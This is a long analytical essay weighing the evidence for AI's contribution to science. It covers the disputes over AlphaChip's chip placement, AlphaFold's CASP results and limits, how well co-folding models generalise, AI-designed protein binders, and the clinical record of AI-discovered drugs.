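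Markov also objects that the six hours leave out the pre-training. By the paper's own figures, pre-training used 20 graphics processors for 48 hours, or 960 processor-hours, while fine-tuning one block used 16 processors for at most six hours, or 96 processor-hours. Pre-training adds 192 processor-hours per block if it is shared among five blocks, which is twice the maximum for fine-tuning, but only about 10 if it is shared among a hundred. So the omission matters a lot to a company with a few blocks to place, but little to one that reuses the network for years.

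The paper had a third baseline, simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where *T*, the "temperature", falls as the run goes on. At *T* = 0.005, a change that adds 0.005 to the cost survives 37% of the time, and at *T* = 0.001 less than 1% of the time. The early tolerance for bad changes helps the program escape from mediocre layouts. In their 2020 preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Google team gave annealing the same inputs and cost function as their own method. But Markov points out that the *Nature* paper reports no finished-chip measurements for annealing, and argues that the team had set it up poorly.

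### Two tests of simulated annealing

A second group at Google, with Markov as a co-author, tested that suspicion in an internal study called "Stronger Baselines". They gave the annealer two more kinds of move and better starting layouts, and ran it as 320 parallel processes. They compared it with Google's reinforcement learning on 20 TPU blocks and 17 older public circuits from IBM, and concluded that annealing, properly set up, beat reinforcement learning. RePlAce also did well on some of the public circuits. Markov reports that on one, AlphaChip's layout needed 60% more wire than RePlAce's. He blames the coarse grid, which forces small macros apart.

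Google declined to publish the study in 2022 and fired a researcher who had worked on it. The researcher sued for wrongful dismissal. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, write that a Google committee found the study's conclusions unsupported by its experiments. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which reinforcement learning beat the "stronger" annealer. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns unpublished work on secret TPU blocks.

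In January 2022 Google released Circuit Training, a public version of the method. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UCSD, tested it on three open processor designs (Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group), each in two manufacturing technologies, and on the 17 IBM circuits. The team compared Google's program with human experts, annealing (320 processes for 12.5 hours), a commercial placer from Cadence, RePlAce, and a newer academic program. They trained Google's program from scratch with eight graphics processors and 26 collectors, which are processes that play out layouts for the program to learn from. Annealing and human experts generally did better than Google's program, but it beat RePlAce.

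The study is also not fully independent. Kahng had helped develop RePlAce and, according to Markov, had reviewed the *Nature* paper. But when the paper came out, Kahng wrote a commentary praising it, and he later retracted the commentary.

### Google's objections and the updated assessment

Goldie and Mirhoseini told The Register (2023) that the UCSD team had not implemented their method accurately, mainly because it had skipped pre-training. In a longer reply with Dean, they added that the team had used 26 collectors and 8 graphics processors, compared with 512 and 16 in the *Nature* paper. They also said it had stopped training before the program had finished learning and had used outdated test chips.

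The UCSD team repeated the study with these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025, covers the same three designs in three technologies, including an open 7-nanometre one. It also adds a 7-nanometre version of Ariane that Google had published. The team also ran the pre-trained AlphaChip network that Google released in August 2024.

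Annealing found the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine combinations of design and technology. AlphaChip did so in the other three, twice with Google's pre-training and once when trained from scratch. Annealing's finished layouts also used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's in seven cases, but AlphaChip had less total delay in most of them. The commercial placer used between 9% and 34% less wire than AlphaChip in all nine. The gaps are especially large for BlackParrot, shown here in the 7-nanometre technology:

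| Method | Wire in the finished layout (m) | Total delay of late signals (ns) | Running time (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 11.4 | 2,044 | 56 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.9 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 6.7 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Commercial placer | 6.1 | 240 | 0.7 |
| Human expert | 6.5 | 357 | under 12 |

AlphaChip did better on Ariane, a smaller design, where it used less wire than the human expert in two of the three technologies.

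The wirelength results are more trustworthy than the timing results. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7 nanometres, the total delay of its layouts ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, so a single timing comparison is weak evidence for or against AlphaChip. Wirelength hardly varied between runs. Annealing's average wirelength was 11% lower than AlphaChip's, a gap more than seven times the spread in AlphaChip's results.

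The updated assessment only partly answers the objection about pre-training. Google pre-trained the released network on 20 TPU blocks, as it did the network in the *Nature* paper. The released network helped on a very large design, where training from scratch failed. But The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that Google recommends further pre-training on a user's own blocks. The UCSD team tried this with altered copies of its test designs and got worse results than with Google's network. Near-copies are a poor substitute for a company's archive of varied blocks, and nobody outside Google can check how much such an archive helps without access to the TPU blocks.

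The team increased its computing power by raising the number of collectors from 26 to 256, half of Google's 512, and kept eight graphics processors. It argues that fewer collectors only slow the training down, and quotes a 2022 paper in which Google researchers recommend an eight-processor set-up. Its best evidence is that its runs on Google's own Ariane test reached a proxy cost of 0.761, lower than the 0.787 Google had published. This makes it unlikely that the smaller set-up was a serious handicap. Still, the team did not match the original hardware, so its statement that no gap remains is slightly too strong.

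Lack of convergence is no longer much of an objection, because the team doubled training from 200 to 400 rounds and restarted most failed runs at least twice. Some runs still failed, and when two runs used identical settings on the same machine, one could succeed and the other fail. An engineer with a deadline would consider that instability a drawback of the method.

The new test chips address the complaint about old technology, but not the complaint that they differ from Google's chips. Google's public Ariane file lacks the timing and layout information needed to finish the chip, so the team could measure only estimated wirelength and proxy cost on it. The open 7-nanometre technology is an academic one from Arizona State University and the chip designer Arm, not one that factories use to make chips. Testing the 2021 claim directly would require the TPU blocks or disguised versions of them,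 and Google has released neither.

Goldie and colleagues had also complained that the commercial placer was years newer than their method. The updated assessment includes a 2019 version of the placer, which used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip on the 7-nanometre Ariane, though its total delay was somewhat larger. So a strong commercial alternative existed before the *Nature* paper. Google's researchers could have included it in their comparison, but they say the vendors' licences forbade publishing such a comparison.

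On another point, the new data support Google. In 2023 the UCSD team suspected that AlphaChip depended on rough starting positions supplied by commercial software, because removing them had lengthened the wires by up to 10%. In the new tests, removing the starting positions made no meaningful difference.

### Did AlphaChip optimise the wrong thing?

The BlackParrot results also show that the proxy cost can be a very poor guide to layout quality. The human expert's layout had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's, 1.19 against 0.91, yet it used 27% less wire and had a quarter of the total delay. Nearly all of the human layout's penalty came from density and congestion. The UCSD team gave these far more weight than the *Nature* paper states, following the public code and advice from Google engineers. The crowding did no harm, since the software routed both layouts without breaking any design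 rules.

Cheng and colleagues examined this more systematically. They ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane by proxy cost and by the quality of the finished chip. For a random pair of layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had less wire about 70% of the time, but better timing only about half the time, as expected by chance.

Goldie and colleagues objected to the earlier version of this test because the team included only layouts with a low proxy cost. They also argued that training targets in machine learning are often only loosely related to the real goal. Leaving out bad layouts does weaken a correlation, and the proxy cost may well be good at rejecting terrible ones. But designers choose among good layouts, and for those the proxy cost is of little use in predicting timing.

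Annealing minimises the same proxy cost as AlphaChip. When it reaches a lower proxy cost with a fraction of the computing power, this is strong evidence that reinforcement learning was not needed to optimise that cost. Because the proxy is a weak guide to the quality of the finished chip, this is much weaker evidence that annealing designs better chips. On BlackParrot, in an older 45-nanometre technology, annealing's layout had twice the total delay of AlphaChip's. The human experts and the commercial placer are the stronger baselines for finished chips.

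For that 45-nanometre BlackParrot design, pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial placer. These figures count one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.

### *Nature*'s addendum and the dispute in 2026

*Nature* attached a note to the paper in September 2023, saying it was investigating the performance claims. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum in which the Google team described the method in more detail. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor's letter saying there was "little that actually needs correcting", which they regard as a complete vindication. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quotes Markov as saying that none of the major concerns had been addressed.

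The investigation gives some reason to believe that the team reported its results honestly. It does not settle whether AlphaChip beats the best alternative, because the addendum contains no new comparison on chips that others can test. According to the addendum, AlphaChip has placed blocks with more than 500 macros in production, so Cheng and colleagues built a test with 532 macros by joining four copies of Google's Ariane. Annealing took 10 hours to produce a layout with 12% less estimated wire than the one pre-trained AlphaChip produced in 189 hours.

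Each side has accused the other of withholding data. Goldie and colleagues said in 2024 that they had asked the UCSD team more than ten times for files needed to repeat its tests. The UCSD team has since published its code and data, although one of the three technologies it used belongs to a manufacturer and remains restricted. Google has published most of its code and the pre-trained network, but not the blocks on which it trained and tested the method. Patrick Madden, who researches chip placement, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running AlphaChip on public benchmarks.

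Google had not published such a comparison by 2026. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction of the 2021 results by outsiders. Markov's critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, whose publisher has since added an expression of concern while it investigates the article's content and disclosures. Goldie and colleagues had complained that Markov did not disclose his part in "Stronger Baselines", one of the studies he reviewed. But the UCSD measurements do not depend on his article.

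Other researchers still work on reinforcement learning for chip layout, and some are trying to replace the proxy cost. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip learns inefficiently because its rewards are sparse, and that a good layout also depends on factors such as power delivery. The paper proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead.

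### What production use can prove

Google's main answer to its critics is that it uses the method in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Google's Axion processor. They argue that a company would be very unlikely to accept inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar project just to support a research paper. They also say that the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the method.

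This is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts can be manufactured and that experienced engineers found them good enough to use repeatedly. The rising numbers suggest that the engineers were satisfied with the earlier layouts. But a company can reasonably adopt a tool that is only as good as another, particularly if it owns the tool and has already paid for the computers. The list leaves out how many layouts the engineers rejected, how much they edited the ones they kept, and how long the same blocks would have taken with the best commercial software.

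Google did compare AlphaChip with strong alternatives once, in May 2020. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts that AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers had produced for 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. If two methods were equally good, a split of 13 to 4 or wider would occur about 5% of the time.

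These results may be compatible with UCSD's. AlphaChip had trained on TPU blocks and may be much better on similar ones, or Google's engineers may have tuned the commercial placers less well than specialists would have. The blind study is the best evidence for AlphaChip, but outsiders can't verify it or determine which explanation is right because Google has not published the layouts and settings.

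Use outside Google is even harder to interpret. The chipmaker MediaTek says, in a statement included in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, that it has extended the method and combined it with the industry's best practices. Any improvement might come from the extensions or those practices rather than from the original method.

A better layout brings a chip to market sooner only if the project was waiting for macro placement. Mirhoseini and colleagues estimate that their method could save thousands of hours of human effort per chip generation. But engineers can work on many blocks at once, so saving those hours might shorten the schedule by a few weeks or not at all. Google has published no schedules that would show whether its chips were finished sooner.

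OpenAI has made a bolder claim, reported in *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026), that AI assistance helped it halve the typical development time for Jalapeño, its first custom chip. OpenAI added in November 2026 that its models had optimised circuits in the finished silicon. The work covers far more of the design process than macro placement, so the saving could be real and large. But the typical time is based on other chips, made by other teams with different budgets and goals, and no second team designed Jalapeño without AI for comparison.

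## Proteins: strong blind tests and weaker evidence of downstream gains

No neutral contest has settled the dispute over AlphaChip, but biologists have used one since 1994 to test rival methods of predicting protein shapes. That contest is the main reason to trust the central claim about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines much of what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, count about 130,000 distinct structures that biologists have solved by experiment, which cover fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

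AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from many other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, the amino acids there are probably near each other in the folded protein. Enough of these pairs rule out most shapes, so the model can do well even on a protein with no close relative of known structure.

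### How CASP scores predictions

The contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), takes place every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet released. Teams get the sequences and submit their predictions before they see the structures, so no model can have trained on the answers. All the teams predict the same proteins, so each team's results can be compared with the others'.

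The main score, GDT_TS, measures how much of the protein is in the right place. Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as it can. It then finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions, and averages the four:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores about 84. CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Up to 2016, the winning teams' averages rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

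Teams now also compete on harder tasks, such as predicting how several proteins fit together. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the news agency Xinhua, that a Chinese team took several first places at CASP17 with EnsembleFold, which runs several prediction programs and picks among their structures. They give ranks but no scores, so readers can't tell how closely EnsembleFold's predictions matched the experimental results.

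### Predictions against experimental maps

X-ray crystallography produces a map of where a protein's electrons are, and experimenters then fit atoms into it, so the resulting structure is partly an interpretation. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with the maps. Many matched remarkably closely, but others did not, including some in which AlphaFold had very high confidence. The errors included whole sections at the wrong angle to each other and local mistakes in the path of the chain. According to Hill and Stein, the comparison covered about 100 structures, and roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

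The predictions also leave out drugs, metals and other molecules that can change a protein's shape. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and doing experiments when the details matter.

A predicted structure can save experimenters work even if it is treated only as a hypothesis. X-ray detectors record the brightness of each reflection but lose its phase, which crystallographers need to calculate the map. The easiest way to recover the phases is molecular replacement, which uses phases from a similar structure. In another study, Terwilliger's team took 215 recent structures that had required extra experiments to get the phases, probably because molecular replacement had failed. With AlphaFold's predictions as starting models, molecular replacement succeeded for 208, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia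 and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024). The apparent earlier failures make this a strong baseline, but Terwilliger's study did not measure how much time a laboratory would have saved.

### Binding predictions on unfamiliar cases

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein's pocket. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the protein and the ligand together. Researchers score the result by the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the ligand's predicted and true atom positions. If atom *i* is off by a distance *d*ᵢ and the ligand has *n* atoms, then

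$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}{n}}$$

and anything under 2 Å usually counts as a success. On a standard test set, PoseBusters, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 80.5% of cases, or 93.2% when given the location of the pocket, as *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* recounts. A conventional physics-based program manages about 60% with the same help.

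Those figures are weak evidence of performance on new kinds of molecule. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that 87% of the PoseBusters complexes scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to something in the training data. Their score multiplies the fraction of the pocket that two complexes share by how well their ligands overlap in shape and chemistry. If the overlaps are 80% and 50%, the similarity is 40. A test set can postdate the training data and still contain many near-repeats, because chemists keep publishing variants of the same drugs in the same proteins.

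The team built a larger benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff, and tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on it. All four did worse on complexes that were less similar to their training data. IPT's *Co-Folding Models* reports that their success rate on the most novel poses was about 20%.

The unfamiliar complexes don't seem to be inherently harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the correct protein shape, it did about as well on unfamiliar complexes as on familiar ones. When the models failed, they had usually found the right pocket but put the ligand in it the wrong way.

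As a crude baseline, the team copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and made small adjustments. On familiar cases, this came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate, measured by RMSD. Nobody could use this method in practice, because choosing the best complex to copy required knowing the answer, but it shows how much of a high score could come from memorization alone. Boltz-2 was no better than its predecessor on unfamiliar complexes, even though it was trained on 20 more months of the same kind of data.

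Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, went further and deliberately disrupted the binding pockets. They first replaced every amino acid that touches ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, in the enzyme CDK2. One version used only glycine, which has almost no side chain, and this removed most of what holds ATP in place. Another used only phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. All four models tested still predicted ATP in its original position in the glycine version. In the phenylalanine version, two still placed it entirely inside the pocket, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

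They then made similar changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among the complexes it had originally predicted correctly, the ligand stayed in the same pose more than half the time, whichever change they made.

Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the right answers are inferences from chemistry. The test is also a bit unfair to the models, which have to put the ligand somewhere even if it would float away. That may explain why they left ATP in an emptied pocket, but not why they placed atoms on top of each other. The models do sometimes respond correctly. When Masters and colleagues added a methyl group to a sugar, which weakens its binding to the protein, one model, Chai-1, moved the sugar out of the pocket at once. Still, a chemist improving a drug needs to know what small changes do, and a model that repeats a memorized pose can't predict their effects.

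Co-folding does better in a large test on one viral protein. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the 557 ligands within 2 Å of their positions in experimental structures, all determined after the models' training cutoffs. But reviewers for the journal eLife noted that docking was better at picking out promising new molecules, the task that would speed up an early drug search.

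Newer models may be overcoming this weakness. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar Runs N' Poses cases. The blogger Philipp Dubach gives the figures as 50% against roughly 23%. A public version of the benchmark, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, has 76 complexes in that group. With that many cases, chance could move a 50% score by about 11 points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap. Scientific American reports that Isomorphic has kept the system private, so outsiders cannot test it on the altered pockets.

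General-purpose AI agents also rely on similar proteins that are already known. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on predicting structures from CASP16 without specialised neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. With the databases, agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close structural match, but less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had none.

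### Protein design and the meaning of a hit rate

Designers can also start with a shape and look for a sequence that folds into it. Often they want a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target and might become a drug. They pick a patch on the target's surface, and a generative model such as RFdiffusion turns random positions into a backbone that fits the patch. A second model, such as ProteinMPNN, proposes amino acids that should fold into that backbone. *Latent-X* (2025) describes a model that generates structure and sequence together.

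Designers reject most candidates before laboratory testing. They run each sequence through a structure predictor and discard those whose predicted shape doesn't match the intended one. A laboratory then makes the remaining proteins and measures whether they bind.

What counts as binding is a choice. Chemists describe a binder's strength by its dissociation constant, *K*, where a lower value means tighter binding. At a binder concentration *c*, the fraction of target molecules with a binder attached is

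$$\frac{c}{c + K}$$

At a concentration of 100 nanomolar, a binder with *K* = 10 nanomolar occupies 91% of the target and one with *K* = 1,000 nanomolar occupies 9%. A laboratory that accepts any detectable binding might count both as hits, while one that requires *K* below 100 nanomolar would count only the first.

The choice of target affects the hit rate at least as much. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Adaptyv, a company that tests binders and runs open design competitions, did the laboratory tests. According to Adaptyv's figures, quoted in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026), 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 26.8%. The hit rate on the target TREM2 was 80%. *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*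 (Constantin, 2026) notes that the laboratory confirmed none of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein. If two equally skilled designers worked on only these two targets, one who sent half of the designs to TREM2 would report a 40% hit rate, and one who sent a tenth would report 8%.

"14 of 15 targets" also depends on how many designs the laboratory tested. If each design has a probability *h* of binding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

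$$1 - (1 - h)^n$$

The number of successful targets is much less impressive than the hit rate, because Adaptyv tested an average of 88 designs per target. A hit rate of only 3% would then give a 93% chance of success on each target, or 14 out of 15. At that rate, ten designs per target would give a 26% chance.

Adaptyv's own competitions offer a better comparison than hit rates from other papers, because the target and the laboratory are the same. In its open TREM2 competition, entrants' small binders designed from scratch had a hit rate of 38.3%, less than half of Claude's rate for the same type of design. Claude clearly produced good designs, but it is less clear why it did better than the entrants. Wilke points out that Claude used existing design tools, some of which may be newer than the entrants' tools, and had access to earlier results on these well-known targets. It also had about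 16,000 words of instructions that a protein-design expert must have written.

Money may have mattered too, although Wilke thinks leading groups use similar amounts of computing. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, counts 12,500 hours on high-end graphics processors for the run that covered all the targets, and guesses that testing cost more than $100,000. Horsman thinks the real advance is that people who aren't protein designers can now run the specialist tools in plain language. That could save a lot of time, and Anthropic says the task has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Measuring the time saved would require timing specialists who had the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

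In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that its models, working through reasoning and code, designed proteins that bound to five targets. Ranking these designs against Claude's would require a test with the same targets, threshold and number of designs.

### What biologists did with AlphaFold

AlphaFold has been public since July 2021, long enough for economists to look for effects on biology as a whole. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) examined 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group. Google DeepMind supported the work, according to the lab's *Impacts of AI in science*. The study used citations to identify researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 and compared them with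 others in structural biology. It made the same comparison for researchers who build on other recent advances in the field.

Researchers linked to AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline, a bigger difference than for the other advances. They published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights that papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely as baseline papers to be cited in clinical articles. But when Ampudia Vicente and Richardson analyzed researchers instead of papers, they found no significant increase in clinical citations.

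These are associations. The study matched researchers on their earlier careers, but busier or better-funded laboratories may still have taken up AlphaFold first, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A citation is also weak evidence of use, because someone who solves many structures has many occasions to cite AlphaFold, whether or not it helped.

Hill and Stein instead looked at total deposits and found that biologists deposited experimental structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before. The two results may be compatible. If AlphaFold's users had accounted for a sixth of all deposits, a 47% rise in theirs would add only 8% to the total, which is easy to miss. Alternatively, the users may already have been more productive than other researchers.

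AlphaFold changed how crystallographers work. Before its release, they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and more than half of the reported starting models for proteins with no similar known structure came from AlphaFold. This step is now faster, but crystallographers still have to grow the crystal and collect the X-ray data, which may be why the total has barely changed.

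For research beyond structure determination, Hill and Stein had a better comparison group. Proteins that already had an experimental structure gained little from AlphaFold, while those without one got a predicted structure. Across 546,646 proteins, the number of papers on each group had followed similar trends before 2021. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Papers on the unsolved group also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it more likely that AlphaFold caused the shift.

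This shows that biologists shifted their focus, not necessarily that they did more research. Suppose they publish 1,000 papers a year on each group, then shift 100 of those papers from the solved proteins to the unsolved ones. The ratio becomes 1,100 to 900, a rise of 22%, but the total is still 2,000 papers.

Almost all the measures in these studies are of output, such as deposits, papers and citations. An experimental structure is closer to an outcome than a paper is, because it is a piece of knowledge, but a count of structures doesn't show how much each one mattered. It is easier to find individual outcomes than to add them up. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to learn how sperm and egg cells fuse. Her team used AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, to guess that it joins two other proteins on the sperm to recognise the egg.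 They confirmed this by experiment, but nobody knows how long the discovery would have taken without the prediction.

Many people expected the largest benefit in drug discovery. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, an early step towards a drug, and found no significant rise for the previously unsolved proteins by 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and companies leave much of this work unpublished. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure alone is not enough to start a drug project, because biologists first have to learn what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. The number of papers on these proteins' role in disease has risen sharply since 2023, so the binding tests may come later.

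## Chemistry and drug discovery: from a promising molecule to a useful one

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. A molecule that binds well in a test tube may still be toxic, break down in the liver or have no effect on the disease. Chemists now use AI to design such molecules in months instead of years, but finding out whether the molecules help patients still takes most of a decade.

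### How long a drug takes

A drug project usually begins with a target, a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that affects it, then make variants that are stronger, safer and easier to absorb. Researchers then test for safety in animals before running three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety in a few dozen people, phase II tests for signs of benefit in patients, and phase III measures the benefit in hundreds or thousands of them.

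*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) estimated how long each stage takes and how often a project gets through it. The last column is a rough judgement of where AI saves time today.

| Stage | Years | Projects that succeed | Does AI save time? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Finding a first active molecule | 1.0 | 80% | Yes |
| Turning it into a good starting point | 1.5 | 75% | Yes |
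| Improving it | 2.0 | 85% | Yes |
| Animal and other safety studies | 1.0 | 69% | A little |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% | Hardly |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% | Hardly |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% | Hardly |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | Hardly |

The three design stages take 4.5 of the 13.5 years. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with generative AI, says it needs 12 to 18 months on average to reach a preclinical candidate, the molecule that goes on to formal safety studies. It says the usual time is 2.5 to 4 years. The company picks its own projects, so some of the difference may come from choosing easier ones.

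Suppose that AI really does cut the design stages from 4.5 years to 18 months. Then *p*, the share of the timeline that AI affects, is one third, *s* is 3, and Amdahl's law gives

$$S = \frac{1}{2/3 + 1/9} \approx 1.29$$

The drug arrives after 10.5 years instead of 13.5, which would benefit patients. But even instant design would leave nine years of work, making the whole process at most 1.5 times faster. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) puts the trials longer, at about a decade on average, which would reduce the gain further.

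Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports a more modest claim from Roche, that AI helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than conventional methods. If that means a quarter less time on all three design stages, Roche saved about a year.

AI could help much more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail. Multiplying the last four success rates in the table gives 12%, so companies start human trials of eight or nine drugs for each one that reaches the market. Raising phase II success from 34% to 50% would bring that down to about six. Most drugs fail in phase II, often because the target turns out not to matter much in the disease, which a better-designed molecule can't fix.

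### The DDR1 inhibitors of 2019

Insilico first drew wide attention by showing how quickly it could design and test new molecules. *Deep learning enables rapid identification of potent DDR1 kinase inhibitors* (Zhavoronkov et al., 2019) described a generative model that proposed molecules to block DDR1, an enzyme linked to fibrosis (scarring of tissue). The team trained the model on a large library of molecules and on known inhibitors of DDR1 and other enzymes. It produced 30,000 structures, which the team narrowed to 40 and then to six. Choosing the six took 21 days, and making and testing them brought the total to 46 days. Four worked in biochemical tests, two of these also worked in cells, and the team tried one in mice.

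Walters and Murcko (2020), two experienced drug designers, pointed out in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry* that the best molecule closely resembled ponatinib, a leukaemia drug already on the market. Ponatinib also blocks DDR1 at about the same concentration. The main difference is that the new molecule has a small ring, an isoxazole, in place of an amide group in the middle, a swap that medicinal chemists make routinely. Walters and Murcko asked that papers on generative models show each new molecule next to the most similar ones in the training data.

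The DDR1 molecules worked, and the best one was new in the narrow sense that nobody had reported it. Its resemblance to ponatinib mostly undermines the claim of speed, because a chemist who started from ponatinib and tried obvious changes might also have found a potent inhibitor within weeks. Nobody ran that comparison. Zhavoronkov and a co-author defended the work in a published reply.

### Halicin, an antibiotic

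A better-controlled early result came from a search for antibiotics. Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 of them, about 5%, slowed its growth. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to rank about 6,000 other molecules, most of them once developed as drugs. Of the 99 top-ranked molecules they tested, 51 slowed the bacterium's growth. They also tested 63 of the lowest-ranked molecules, and only two slowed it.

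The low-ranked molecules provide a comparison that most reports of hit rates lack. The network's ranking was clearly informative, and testing the molecules it ranked highly gave about ten times as many hits per test as the original screen. Part of that gain may come from molecules that a chemist could also have picked out because they resemble known antibiotics. The team therefore concentrated on one that did not, a compound that other researchers had investigated as a diabetes treatment, and named it halicin. It cured mice infected with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists all common antibiotics.

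Five years later, halicin had still not entered human trials, so this fast and well-tested discovery has not yet helped patients. The delay is only weak evidence against the neural network, because new antibiotics earn so little money that companies abandon many good ones.

### The clinical record

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gave a first count of how these drugs had done in early trials by the end of 2023. In phase I, 21 of 24 had succeeded, or 88%, compared with a historical average of 40% to 65%. In phase II, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

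Both samples are small. With 21 successes in 24 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, a range entirely above the historical average. With 4 successes in 10 phase II trials, it could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI drugs could be doing much better or much worse than other drugs in that phase.

The higher phase I success rate may mean that AI designs safer, better-absorbed molecules, but the AI drugs also differ from the historical ones in other ways. A company that works on well-understood targets, or gives an old drug a new use, starts with a molecule or mechanism whose risks are partly known. The historical average also covers a different mix of diseases. If the 88% rate held up and nothing else changed, the share of drugs that get from phase I to market would rise from 12% to 19%. That would be a large improvement, but some of the additional drugs that pass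 phase I may fail later.

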